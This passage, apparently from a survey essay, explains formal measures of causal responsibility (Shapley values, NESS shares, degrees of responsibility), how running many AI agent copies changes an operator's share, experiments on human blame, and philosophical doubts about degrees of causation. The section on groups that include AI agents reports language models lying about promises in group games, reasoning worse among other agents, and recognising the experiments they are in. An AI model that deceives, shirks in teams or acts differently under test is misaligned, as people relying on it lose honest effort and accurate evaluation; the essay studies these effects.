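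Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, also use the Shapley value, but for agents whose actions have uncertain effects. They first use a version of the NESS test to decide whether an agent is responsible at all. An agent is responsible if its strategy and those of some group together guarantee the outcome, but the group's strategies alone do not. To measure the degree of responsibility, they let v(S) be the lowest probability of the outcome that the agents outside S could have achieved while the members of S kept to their strategies.

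Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. Neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, car 1 would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. The values of v are then 1 for both cars together, 0.6 for car 1 alone, 0.2 for car 2 alone, and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the empty group. Averaging over the two orders gives

car 1: 1/2 × (0.6 − 0.12) + 1/2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

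car 2: 1/2 × (0.2 − 0.12) + 1/2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

Car 1 gets a larger share because its brakes were more likely to work. The shares add up to 0.88 instead of 1 because the cars could not have lowered the probability of a crash below 0.12.

Each agent then chooses a strategy to maximize its expected reward minus λ times its degree of responsibility, where λ sets the weight on responsibility. If car 1 brakes while car 2 does not, car 1's degree is 0. If car 1 expects car 2 not to brake, it will therefore brake unless not braking raises its expected reward by more than 0.64λ. Mu and Najib give a method for computing Nash equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

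The degree of responsibility and the yes-or-no test can give different results. When only car 1 brakes, nothing guarantees a crash, so car 2 fails the test. But car 2's degree of responsibility is 0.08, because its not braking raised the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.2.

### The additivity axiom

Shapley derived his formula from three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists:

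- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the worth of the whole group, and agents who never add anything get none of it.
- **Symmetry:** renaming the agents does not change their shares.
- **Additivity:** if the worths in two games are added to form a new game, each agent's share in the new game is the sum of its shares in the two.

The committee's NESS shares also satisfy the first two axioms, so only the third rules them out. Braham and van Hees reject the third axiom for single events because combining games changes the causal structure. They dismiss the "transfer axiom", which concerns shifts of voting weight between members, for the same reason. Critics of the normalized Penrose–Banzhaf index object that it violates the transfer axiom.

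The Shapley value can be derived without additivity, however. Friedenberg and Halpern rely on a 1985 theorem by H. P. Young, which replaces additivity with strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity means that if an agent adds at least as much to every group in one case as in another, its share must be at least as large in the first case. Young proved that only the Shapley value satisfies strong monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry.

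The NESS share violates strong monotonicity. Suppose four agents all act, and the outcome requires *a* and *b* and at least one of *c* and *d*. In a second case, it requires either *c* alone or *a*, *b* and *d* together. In both cases *d* makes a difference only when added to the group of *a* and *b*, so strong monotonicity requires *d*'s share to be the same. The Shapley share is 1/12 both times, but the NESS share falls from 1/8 to 1/10. This is because *d* is critical in one set in each case, while the number of sets in which each other agent is critical, added across those agents, rises from seven to nine.

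Braham and van Hees could reply that a share is supposed to depend on how much the others contributed. They could also object that strong monotonicity still compares different causal structures, although it does not combine them. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, partly answers this second objection. He shows that the axioms determine the shares in a game even if they apply only to its subgames, in which some agents are left out, and to sums and differences of these. For the committee, this means considering what members 1 to 4 could have done without member 5, but not an unrelated vote. Neyman also proves that a condition called strong positivity can replace additivity here, so the argument need not assume that shares add up when games are combined.

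## What happens to the shares when agents are split, merged or copied

Each measure starts from a list of agents or acts, and changing the list can change the result even when the events stay the same. In an example from Braham and van Hees, three firms each dump a different toxin into a river. Any one of the toxins is enough to kill all the fish, so each firm has a NESS share of 1/3. If Firm 1 buys Firm 3's business and dumps both firms' toxins, the same toxins enter the river in the same amounts, but only two firms remain. Each can still kill the fish alone, so each has a share of 1/2.

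Firm 2's share has risen from 1/3 to 1/2 because two other firms merged. Those two had a combined share of 2/3 before the merger and have only 1/2 after it, so polluters could reduce their combined share of the harm by merging. Braham and van Hees find this counterintuitive and think Firm 1, the merged firm, should have 2/3.

### Counting acts instead of firms

Their solution is to count acts, using what they call the inner game form. It gives every act that someone actually performed its own imaginary player, who can either perform that act or stay passive. If all the players act, the outcome is what actually happened. The inner game form must also be monotone, which excludes cases where a firm dumps a toxin and its antidote together. An agent's share is then the sum of the NESS shares of its acts:

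β*ᵢ = Σ β(a), over all the acts a that agent i performed.

After the purchase, Firm 1 has two of the three acts and a share of 2/3, while Firm 2 keeps 1/3. The table gives both counts for this case and three variants, with Firm 1's share first.

| What Firms 1 and 2 dumped | What it took to kill the fish | Counting firms | Counting acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ and T₃; T₂ | Any one toxin | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 |
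| T₁ and T₃; T₂ | All three toxins | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| T₁ and T₃; T₂ | T₁ alone, or T₂ and T₃ together | 1, 0 | 4/5, 1/5 |
| 2 liters; 0.5 liters of the same toxin | 1 liter | 1, 0 | 4/5, 1/5 |

In one example, Firm 1 releases two toxins, Firm 2 releases one, and the fish die only if all three are present. Braham and van Hees consider Firm 1 more responsible, other things being equal, because it performed two culpable acts and Firm 2 only one. One could object that Firm 2 could have saved the fish just as surely by withholding its one toxin. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1 for both firms.

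In the third row, Firm 2 has a share only if we count acts rather than firms. Firm 2 could not have killed the fish alone, and it could not have saved them because Firm 1 dumped enough to kill them by itself. But if Firm 1 had dumped only T₃, the fish would have died only because Firm 2 added T₂. Counting acts includes this possibility, while counting firms leaves it out because it treats Firm 1's two acts as a single unit.

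The last row applies the same method to quantities. Half a liter divides both amounts and the threshold evenly, so the inner game form has five players, four for Firm 1 and one for Firm 2. Any two of them are enough to kill the fish. Each player is critical in four pairs, so Firm 1's players account for 16 of the total of 20. A smaller unit that also divides everything evenly gives the same shares. Each firm's share equals its portion of the total amount, so the shares would be the same if killing the fish had taken all 2.5 liters.

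Braham and van Hees assume that every situation has exactly one appropriate inner game form. When all the firms dump the same substance, a common unit of it provides that form, but acts of different kinds have no common unit. Suppose that, before the purchase, Firm 1 poured its toxin from two barrels, neither of which was enough alone. If each barrel counts as an act, Firm 1's share drops from 1/3 to 1/4, because each barrel is critical only in the set of the two barrels, while each rival's toxin is critical in three sets: by itself, with one barrel and with the other. Under the alpha index, which counts only minimal sets, Firm 1's share rises to 1/2. Using the inner game form therefore means deciding what counts as one act instead of what counts as one agent.

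### Weighting the acts

Chockler and Halpern suggest weights for acts of unequal size. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100 pounds, and the porch collapses. Intuitively, the person who dumped 900 pounds is more responsible. The weighted degree of responsibility is

wt(X) / (wt(W) + wt(X)),

where wt(X) is the weight of the person's own act and wt(W) is the smallest total weight of other acts that would have to change to make it decisive. If every act has weight 1, this equals the original 1/(k + 1).

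Chockler and Halpern mistakenly say that the porch can bear 999 pounds and that each person's unweighted degree is 1/2. The two loads come to 1,000 pounds, so the porch would have held if either load had been absent. Each act is therefore decisive without any other act changing, and both people have degree 1 with or without weights.

The example works if the porch can bear less than 100 pounds, say 90. Each load is then enough by itself, and each person's unweighted degree is 1/2. The weighted degrees are 900/(100 + 900) = 0.9 and 100/(900 + 100) = 0.1. The table compares these values with the shares we get by counting every pound as a separate act, assuming that each person could only have dumped the whole load or nothing.

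| Capacity of the porch | Unweighted degrees | Weighted degrees | Shares by the pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 pounds | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| 500 pounds | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| 90 pounds | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 |

Weights make a difference only when neither load is decisive. But the intuition that the larger load is more responsible seems just as strong when the porch can bear 999 pounds, so the weights account for only part of that intuition.

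Weights also do not fully solve the problem of merging. In the 11–0 election, each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If a model represents one voter separately and combines the other ten into a single variable, changing that one variable is enough to make the separate vote decisive, and the voter's degree rises to 1/2. Giving the combined variable a weight of 10, for its ten votes, lowers it to 1/11. Only a weight of 5 restores 1/6, because five of the ten would have to switch, and the modeler has to consider the ten voters separately to find that weight.

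### Running one agent as a thousand copies

The same problem arises for AI agents, which are much easier to copy or combine than firms. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, uses a story about AI agents built on different companies' models to show how hard it is to count the actors involved. Some of them might be 18 separate agents, each with its own tasks and memory, or they might act "in sufficient concert to count as one agent". The paper uses "thin" identity to mean connecting an AI's actions to the humans it acts for. With that connection, a court could add up the shares of all the copies one operator runs, but the total would still depend on how the calculation counts the copies.

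Suppose two operators each run one agent, and both agents publish the same secret file. Either upload would have been enough, so each agent's degree of responsibility, NESS share and Shapley share are all 1/2. If the first operator instead ran 1,000 copies of its agent, each copy could upload the whole file, or each could upload one of 1,000 pieces that are useless without the rest. The table shows the first operator's results in each case if every copy counts as an agent.

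| Measure | One agent | 1,000 copies, whole file each | 1,000 copies, one piece each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility, each copy | 1/2 | 1/1,001 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility, operator | 1/2 | 1,000/1,001 | 1/2 |
| NESS share, all copies together | 1/2 | 1,000/1,001 | practically 0 |
| Shapley share, all copies together | 1/2 | 1,000/1,001 | 1/1,001 |
| Risk taken, each copy or all together | 1 | 1 | 1 |

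The operator's degree in the second row follows Alechina and colleagues' rule for agents who control several acts.

If each copy uploads the whole file, the operator's total rises to almost 1, although each copy's number is tiny. An operator would therefore prefer a judge who looks at one copy at a time. The second operator benefits even more, because its agent's degree and both of that agent's shares drop from 1/2 to 1/1,001 even though the agent did exactly what it did before.

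Dividing the file into pieces has the opposite effect on the shares. Each copy is critical in only one set, the one with all 1,000 pieces and without the other operator's upload. The other operator's upload is critical in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 sets, one for each incomplete selection of pieces. The Shapley share is less extreme, but the copies together still receive only 1/1,001, because they complete the file first only if the other agent joins last. Under either measure, an operator can shift nearly all of the responsibility onto someone else by dividing the same work among more copies. Each copy's degree of responsibility stays at 1/2, because the copy would still be decisive if the other agent refrained.

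### Counting a thousand copies as one agent

Suppose 10,000 instances all act, and one operator runs 1,000 of them. The other 9,000 each count as a separate agent. If the operator's copies also count separately, their shares total 1/10 under both NESS and Shapley, at every threshold. The results are very different if the copies count as one agent that either acts with all 1,000 or does nothing.

| Measure | Any one enough | Majority needed | All needed |
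|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility, each copy | 1/10,000 | 1/5,000 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility, counted as one | 1/9,001 | 1/4,001 | 1 |
| NESS or Shapley share, copies added up | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| NESS share, counted as one | 1/9,001 | almost 1 | 1/9,001 |
| Shapley share, counted as one | 1/9,001 | about 1/9 | 1/9,001 |

If any one instance is enough or all are needed, the merged agent is one of 9,001 equal players, and merging makes the operator's share about 900 times smaller. If a majority is needed, merging increases the share. The 1,000 merged copies are critical whenever between 4,001 and 5,000 of the other 9,000 instances are in the set. Nearly all selections of the others fall in this range, since most contain close to 4,500. The NESS share counts every selection equally, so the operator gets almost all the responsibility, even though the other 9,000 instances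 acted in the same way. The Shapley share gives equal weight to each of the 9,001 positions in which the operator could join, and 1,000 of them are in the range, so the operator's share is about 11%.

Treating the copies as one agent is easiest to justify if a shared policy makes them all act alike, because they could not have acted separately. An operator whose copies can act differently has a weaker case for being counted once, though it may still want that if any one copy was enough to cause the outcome.

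### Independence of group composition

Heitzig and Hiller avoid this dependence on counting by requiring two conditions:

- **Independence of group composition:** a group's responsibility stays the same if one member takes over all of another member's choices.
- **Independence of others' agency:** a group's responsibility stays the same if an uncertain process that nobody controls replaces the choices of someone outside the group.

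They point out that these conditions together rule out dividing a group's responsibility equally among its members, as well as measures based on power indices such as the Penrose–Banzhaf index. In the example of the polluting firms, the second condition implies that Firm 2's responsibility does not change if the decisions of Firms 1 and 3 are replaced with two leaks that may or may not happen. Making the same replacement after Firm 1 has bought Firm 3 produces the same two possible leaks, so Firm 2's responsibility must be the same before and after the purchase. Equal division gives Firm 2 a share of 1/3 before the purchase and 1/2 after it. It also violates the first condition, because the shares of Firms 1 and 3 add up to 2/3 before the purchase, but the merged firm gets 1/2.

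The inner game form passes the purchase test because Firm 2's share is 1/3 both before and after the purchase. But if leaks replace the other firms' acts, Firm 2 keeps its 1/3 only if the leaks also count as players. The other 2/3 then goes to the leaks, so the responsible agents' shares no longer add up to one.

Heitzig and Hiller's own measures treat any group as a single agent, even if its members don't share an identity or can't communicate, and treat everyone else's choices as unknowns. An operator that acts with 1,000 of the 10,000 instances has taken a risk of 1 at all three thresholds, whether the copies count as one agent or a thousand. Each copy also has a risk of 1, so the operator gains nothing by copying, dividing or merging its agents.

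The drawback is that the members' values do not add up to the group's. Heitzig and Hiller defend this with the example of two people who shoot a third at the same time. On some views of complicity, each is more than half as responsible as someone who shoots alone. Their values would then add up to more than 100 percent, so one has to accept such totals or give up adding. But if the values cannot be added, a court cannot use them to split damages between two operators.

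A group can even have less responsibility than one of its members. Suppose one operator runs all 10,000 instances, harm occurs only if at least 5,001 of them act, and only one does. That instance has taken a risk of 1, because it could not know that the others would refrain. The operator, counted as the group of all 10,000, has taken no risk, because its other instances made the act harmless.

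## Experiments on how people assign responsibility in groups

Psychologists have tested several of these measures by asking people to rate the members of a team that has just won or lost. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the blame*, were the first to test Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility this way. Each of their 69 participants joined three computer players in a game where each player had twelve seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. After each of ten rounds, participants saw all four answers and rated each player's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10. Depending on the version of the game, the team won if all four players were within 2 of the correct count, if at least one was exactly right, or if the four errors added up to no more than 6.

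Suppose the group wins a round only if every player's error is at most 2, and the errors are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Neither of the two players who missed the limit could have saved the round alone, so the but-for test gives everyone 0. The degree of responsibility is 1/2, or 5 on the scale, for each of those two players and 0 for the others. A simpler rule that sets responsibility equal to the size of the error gives 4, 3, 2 and 1.

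The median correlation with a participant's ratings was 0.61 for the degree of responsibility, 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for the size of the error. The degree of responsibility best fitted the ratings of 52 participants, the size of the error best fitted those of the other 17, and the but-for test was the best fit for none. But ratings rose gradually with the error instead of jumping at the limit, so participants also blamed players for mistakes that changed nothing.

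### Teams whose members have different roles

Equal division of blame could explain much of this result. When any one failure is enough to lose (T = 1), the degree of responsibility and the equal share are both one over the number of players who failed. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) separates the two by giving team members different roles. In its first experiment, 83 students in Jerusalem read about a team of four chefs on a cooking show. A and B each make a starter, C makes the main course and D makes the dessert. The team wins if C, D and at least one of A and B succeed.

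A's mean blame on a seven-point scale was 5.55 when all four chefs failed, 5.43 when only C succeeded, and 4.46 when only B succeeded. Three chefs failed in each of the last two cases, so dividing blame equally would give A the same share in both. A's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if only C succeeded but 1/4 if only B succeeded, because B would have to fail before A's starter could matter.

It also predicts that A should be blamed more when C succeeds than when everyone fails, in which case A's degree of responsibility is 1/3. C's success did not raise A's blame in this experiment or in a second one, in which 61 students in London rated players of a computer game. In the second experiment, A's blame rose from 5.75 to 6.95 out of 10 when both C and D succeeded, which made A's failure decisive.

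The value of 1/4 depends on the 2001 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. Under the later versions, if B succeeded, A did not cause the loss because the team had its good starter. A's degree of responsibility is then 0, as are A's NESS and Shapley shares. Participants still gave A substantial blame, which suggests that they were partly judging A's performance rather than its effect.

In a third experiment, 40 people in the United States rated responsibility in a team of four that wins if D succeeds and either C succeeds or A and B both do. The table shows their mean ratings when all four members failed, next to the values under each measure.

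| Player | Mean blame (0–20) | Degree of responsibility | Counting several paths | NESS share | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 19.25 | 1/2 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 7/12 |
| C | 15.35 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/10 | 1/4 |
| B | 13.35 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/10 | 1/12 |
| A | 13.00 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/10 | 1/12 |

The degree of responsibility fails to distinguish D from C because it considers only the easiest way to make each of them decisive. Zultan and colleagues therefore propose a refinement that counts several paths. If a player could become decisive through separate sets of n₁, n₂, … changes, they replace k in the formula with

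1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …).

D becomes decisive if C succeeds, which is one change, or if A and B both succeed, which is two. So k is 2/3 and D's responsibility is 0.6.

The NESS and Shapley shares, which Zultan and colleagues did not test, also put the players in the right order. C's blame fell from 15.35 to 11.87 when B succeeded, which surprised Zultan and colleagues but is what both shares predict. When B succeeds, C's failure can combine only with A's to make the team lose, rather than with either A's or B's, so C's NESS share falls from 3/10 to 1/5 and C's Shapley share from 1/4 to 1/6. But both of A's shares double, and A's blame did not rise.

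The shares predict the size of the differences much less accurately. They make D five or seven times as responsible as A, but D's rating was only about one and a half times A's. The four ratings add up to about 61, three times the maximum for one player, so they do not look like portions of a fixed amount.

### How critical a person seemed beforehand

Suppose several people watch an attack that any one of them could have stopped, and nobody helps. Each failure to help was decisive, so each bystander's degree of responsibility is 1, however many there were. Yet people feel less responsible when others could also help. To account for this, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, also consider how critical a person seemed before anyone acted, and a lone bystander is more critical than one of five.

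In one experiment, 40 online participants judged how critical player A was to various teams, and then how responsible A was for various results. A simple rule predicted the criticality judgments with a correlation of 0.97. The rule assigns a player a criticality of 1 if the team cannot win without that player, and divides the 1 equally among the players when any one of them is enough to win.

The unnormalized Penrose–Banzhaf value, which is the probability that A would be decisive if every other player had an even chance of succeeding, did much worse (0.62). It is equally low for a large team that needs everyone to succeed and a large team that needs only one success, but participants thought A was far more critical to the team that needs everyone.

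| Predictor of responsibility ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| How critical A was beforehand | 0.67 |
| But-for test | 0.74 |
| Degree of responsibility | 0.77 |
| But-for test and criticality | 0.89 |
| Degree of responsibility and criticality | 0.90 |

Criticality clearly matters, but the table is only slight evidence for the degree of responsibility over the but-for test, because the two made nearly identical predictions for the situations that participants rated. Four results for the same team are better evidence because they hold criticality constant. A's mean rating was 48 when two changes would have made A decisive, 58 when one would have, and 82 and 90 in the two cases where A was already decisive. The but-for test cannot explain why participants rated A so highly when A was not decisive.

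These ratings also bear on Halpern's alternative formula, 1/2ᵏ. If ratings rise linearly with the degree of responsibility, the means for k = 0 and k = 2 imply a rating of 57.5 for k = 1 under the original formula and 60.7 under the alternative. The actual mean was 57.6, very close to the original formula's prediction, but the standard deviation was 33, so forty participants are far too few to show which formula fits better. The formulas differ sharply only when k is large, and nobody rated such a case.

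When the number of changes needed was constant, participants gave A more responsibility in teams where A was more critical. With one change needed, for example, A's mean rating was 25 in one team and 66 in another. Criticality could even reverse the predicted order. When all four members failed, participants held A more responsible in a team that needed everyone to succeed than in a team that needed only one success, although A's degree of responsibility is 1/4 in the first team and 1 in the second. Chockler writes that the degree captures how people allocate responsibility at a qualitative level. That seems true only when the team's structure stays the same.

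### Choices and votes

The players in these games failed through lack of skill or bad luck, not by choice. In *The dice are cast* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Kareev, 2010), each of three players chose one of three dice, which differed in price and in their chances of rolling high numbers. The team won if the total exceeded a threshold. Both the choice of die and the roll affected how much responsibility observers assigned, but more observers relied on the choice. This favors measures that depend on what an agent could expect, such as the degree of blame, over those that depend only on what happened.

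Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014), in *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, studied people whose own payoffs were at stake. Their 144 participants formed groups of three voters and three receivers. The voters chose by majority between giving all six people 5 points each and giving each voter 9 and each receiver 1. They voted one after another, and everyone could see the votes. A receiver could then pay one point to take up to seven points from the voters. The table shows the average number of points that receivers took after each way the unequal split could win.

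| Votes in order | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal, unequal, unequal | 1.50 | 1.85 | 0.86 |
| Unequal, unequal, equal | 1.86 | 1.92 | 0.26 |
| Unequal, equal, unequal | 1.68 | 0.07 | 2.39 |
| Equal, unequal, unequal | 0.11 | 1.83 | 2.33 |

Receivers took 2.12 points on average from the voter who completed the majority for the unequal split, and 1.72 from the other voter who supported it while the result was still open. The difference was statistically significant only when the last voter completed the majority. The degree of responsibility and both kinds of share cannot explain this difference, because they ignore the order of the votes. In a 2–1 vote, both supporters were decisive in the but-for sense.

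Heitzig and Hiller's risk measure fits the punishments better than their strict causation, which singles out the voter who completes the majority. The risk measure gives 1 to everyone who supports the unequal split while the result is open and 0 to everyone else, which matches what Bartling and colleagues call an unkind intention. Unkind intention explained 25 percent of the variation in punishment, while completing the majority explained 12 percent. When Bartling and colleagues included several motives in one regression, completing the majority still added about 0.4 points.

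Receivers also punished voters who supported the unequal split but were outvoted. A first voter who was alone in supporting it lost 1.33 points, which fits the risk measure. But a last voter who supported it after the other two had rejected it lost 0.92 points, although this vote carried no risk. Receivers apparently punished voters for wanting the unequal split as well as for making it more likely.

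Some voters seemed to anticipate the extra punishment. Of the 43 who always chose the unequal split when they had the deciding last vote, nine voted for the equal split as second voter after the first had supported the unequal one, which left the decision to the last voter. Second voters in this position ended up with an average of 7.75 points if they left the decision to the last voter and 7.10 if they completed the majority themselves.

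The finding that voters who complete the majority are punished more may not be robust. Kraus (2023), in *An experimental study on responsibility attribution in sequential decision-making*, extended the experiment by varying how participants became voters and by preselecting one of the two splits as a default. In this version, voters who completed the majority did not receive significantly more punishment, and how much receivers punished depended on how unkind the choice was.

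### Doing harm when someone else may do it anyway

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people do more harm when their own choice is unlikely to decide the outcome. Participants could take €10 and have a healthy mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died otherwise, which participants learned afterwards. When 124 people each decided about one mouse, 46.0 percent took the money. Another 128 decided simultaneously in groups of eight, where all eight mice died if anyone took the money. In these groups, 58.6 percent took it, and all the mice died.

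The groups are a threshold case with n = 8 and T = 1, except that not everyone acts. If each of the others takes the money with probability 0.586, a person who takes it has a degree of blame of about 0.21, compared with 1 for someone who decides alone. The risk measure is 1 in both cases. Participants took the money more often in groups, where the degree of blame is lower, which is the "dodging" that Heitzig and Hiller want to rule out.

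Falk and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that the other seven had all refused the money, which would make their own choice decisive. The answers varied widely. Participants who thought this more likely took the money less often, with a rank correlation of −0.54. Among those who were certain that their choice made no difference, 17.9 percent still refused the money.

A second experiment replaced the mouse with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people who decided alone, 39.7 percent took €10 for themselves, compared with 58.3 percent of those in groups, where one selfish choice destroyed all eight donations. When participants unexpectedly had to choose again, the proportion rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups but hardly changed among people deciding alone.

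Participants greatly overestimated their chance of being decisive. Given how often people refused the money in the first round, the chance that seven others would all refuse was 0.22 percent. Outside observers with nothing at stake overestimated this chance about as much, so the participants were probably not adjusting their beliefs to excuse themselves, which would have required underestimating it. With accurate beliefs, even more of them would probably have taken the money.

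In another version, 240 people in groups of eight chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Overall, 72.1 percent took the money. After one person in a group had taken it, about 95 percent of those who followed also took it, and only two of the 30 groups saved their donation.

People could behave this way without feeling less responsible in a group, because refusing €10 helps nobody once someone else has destroyed the donation. Falk and colleagues explain most of their results with a model in which people weigh the money against how morally bad they consider the outcome, multiplied by their chance of preventing it. The model does not assume that people feel their responsibility is divided.

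Even if people did feel less responsible, they could be wrong. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the former chief financial officer of Enron, who went to prison for his part in hiding the company's losses. Fastow said that if he had refused, the company would have found another CFO, "but that doesn't excuse it". Experiments can show how often people use or accept this excuse, but not whether it is a good one. The rating experiments have a similar limit, because a measure that matched every rating would also reproduce any mistakes the raters made.

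### Groups that include AI agents

People sometimes judge an AI system much as they would judge a person in the same role. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a study in which participants read about a human and an AI who both contributed to a harm involving hacking, with the roles swapped in some versions. When the AI had an intermediate level of autonomy, participants attributed more causality and blame to whichever of the two carried out the hacking. The causal measures also do not depend on what kind of agent performed an act. Because the human and the AI played different parts, the study does not show how people would judge many AI agents that all did the same thing.

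Other researchers have studied whether AI agents behave differently when others could act instead. For humans, a common test is the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if at least one person makes a sacrifice. Theory predicts that in a larger group, each person is less likely to volunteer and the group is less likely to have any volunteer at all. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments support the first prediction but typically not the second. Individuals can therefore contribute less without making the group more likely to fail.

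*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) had nine language models play this game and two others after making public promises. In groups of three to ten, the rate of lying in the volunteer's dilemma stayed between 35 and 41 percent, with no trend across group sizes. This is evidence about honesty, and a model could volunteer less in larger groups while keeping its promises equally often.

Effort seems to depend on the model. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tested agents that could query for facts their team needed. Muse Spark 1.1 acquired and passed on less information as the group grew, while another model still queried 96 percent of the time in groups of ten. That model's teams succeeded only 68.9 percent of the time, but this does not indicate shirking. All ten agents had to act correctly, and ten independent agents that are each right 96 percent of the time would all be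 right in only 66.5 percent of cases.

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that models reason worse among other agents and attributes this to social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group. The decline was steeper when the other agents came from the same model family. Reversing the order in which the prompt listed the agents recovered up to 24 percentage points of accuracy. Neither change affects how many others could do the work, so the models may have been deferring to the other agents instead of leaving the work to them.

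*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) tests more directly for diffusion of responsibility by checking whether agents that would prevent a harm on their own fail to prevent it in a team. It concludes that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent such failures. In the terms of Lagnado and colleagues, this makes that agent fully critical.

Language models may recognize the experiment they are in, which is less of a problem with people. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) ran 41,904 trials of classic psychological experiments and found that some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. Its planned tests of the bystander effect are still to come. Asking models how responsible they were may also be uninformative. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents made decisions in pairs, and the responsibility they attributed had little connection with how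 much they had compromised.

The groups studied have also been far smaller than the groups of AI agents that operators can run. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* and *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* tested groups of up to ten, and the people in Falk and colleagues' experiments decided in groups of eight. When any one agent is enough to cause the outcome, the degree of responsibility is a thousand times smaller with 10,000 agents than with ten. No experiment has tested whether people's judgments or the agents' behavior would change nearly as much.

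## Whether causation and responsibility can be divided into shares

The people in these experiments readily rated responsibility on scales from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. Such ratings do not settle whether causation itself comes in degrees, and several philosophers think it does not. Others accept that one agent can contribute more than another but deny that anyone's responsibility decreases just because more people take part.

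### The case against degrees of causation

Sartorio's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* uses a dish made with black beans and cilantro to compare two standards for measuring a cause's contribution. The beans make up most of the dish, but any other beans would have done. The cilantro is a small ingredient, but no other herb could replace it. The beans contribute more under the standard of sufficiency, which measures how close a cause comes to being enough for the effect. The standard of necessity instead measures how close a cause comes to being indispensable, so it ranks the cilantro higher.

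Sartorio considers the two standards equally plausible and sees no principled way to choose between them. She concludes that it makes no sense to ask which ingredient contributed more, because to be a cause is to join with other causes in bringing something about, and no cause does this to a higher degree than another. In the ethics of war, some theorists argue that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to an unjust war. If Sartorio is right, the difference in liability between civilians and soldiers has to rest on something other than the size of their causal contributions.

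In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) make a similar case using their own article as the example. Suppose author A had the idea for it but did almost none of the work, B put in the most hours on tasks that anyone could have done, and C wrote most of the words. One can compare the authors by ideas, hours or words, but adding that one of them did "more causing" does not help.

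They accept that it is reasonable to blame some people more than others for the same outcome, but they think other things that come in degrees can explain why. In an example from Sartorio, three people each release ten liters of toxic liquid near a lake. All of X's liquid reaches the water, none of Y's does, and only a drop of Z's does. We could explain why X is more to blame than Z by saying that X was more of a cause of the pollution, or simply that X caused more pollution. The second explanation works at least as well, and it requires only the amount of pollution to come in degrees.

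Some harms, such as a death, have no amount to divide, and sometimes the agent who contributed the larger amount seems less responsible. Suppose one director's mild carelessness costs a company a million dollars, another's gross negligence costs it a hundred thousand, and the company goes bankrupt. If the second director seems more liable, their degrees of negligence can explain why.

Baron and colleagues generalize this into a strategy of "cutting out the middleman". Anyone who says that one act was more of a cause than another must be able to say why, for instance because it was closer to being necessary. That fact can then explain the difference in responsibility directly. The arithmetic of the measures would not change. Chockler and Halpern's degree would still describe how close an act came to being decisive, and a judge could use it without supposing that it measures an amount of causation.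 Their alternative name for it, "degree of criticality", suits this reading well.

The same strategy might seem to eliminate causation altogether, since one could replace it with whatever explains it. Baron and colleagues therefore add an argument that applies only to degrees. Necessity, sufficiency, effort and the rest all matter for some purposes, so a single degree of causation would have to combine them into one ranking. They compare this to combining voters' preferences and apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. When there are three or more causes to rank, no method of combining several rankings of them can always produce a complete and consistent one while meeting four conditions:

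- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If one cause ranks above another in every respect, it also ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two causes depends only on how those two compare, not on a third.
- No single respect always decides the result.

Suppose the three authors rank A, B, C for ideas, B, C, A for hours and C, A, B for words. A then beats B in two of the three respects, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so ranking them by majority goes in a circle.

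However, Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, and many proposed degrees are numbers. If every respect were measured on the same numerical scale, a weighted average would meet all four conditions. Someone would still have to decide how many hours of work are worth one good idea, and the causal facts do not determine this. The argument is therefore more convincing as an objection to a uniquely correct degree of causation than as a proof that no overall degree is possible.

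### Replies in defense of degrees

Braham and van Hees concede that a single causal contribution has no size. They count contributions instead, so Sartorio's argument does not rule out their NESS shares. But one can still ask why the count should matter more than some other quantity, and the answer is not obvious, since they themselves choose between two ways of counting.

The philosopher Alex Kaiserman makes a different concession. If Alice and Bob surround a tree together, it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did, but she may have contributed more to surrounding it. Kaiserman thinks causes work the same way. Several events together cause an effect, and none is more of a cause than another, but one can contribute more to making the group sufficient for the effect. Baron and colleagues reply that their argument also covers contribution, because something else must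 again determine who contributed more.

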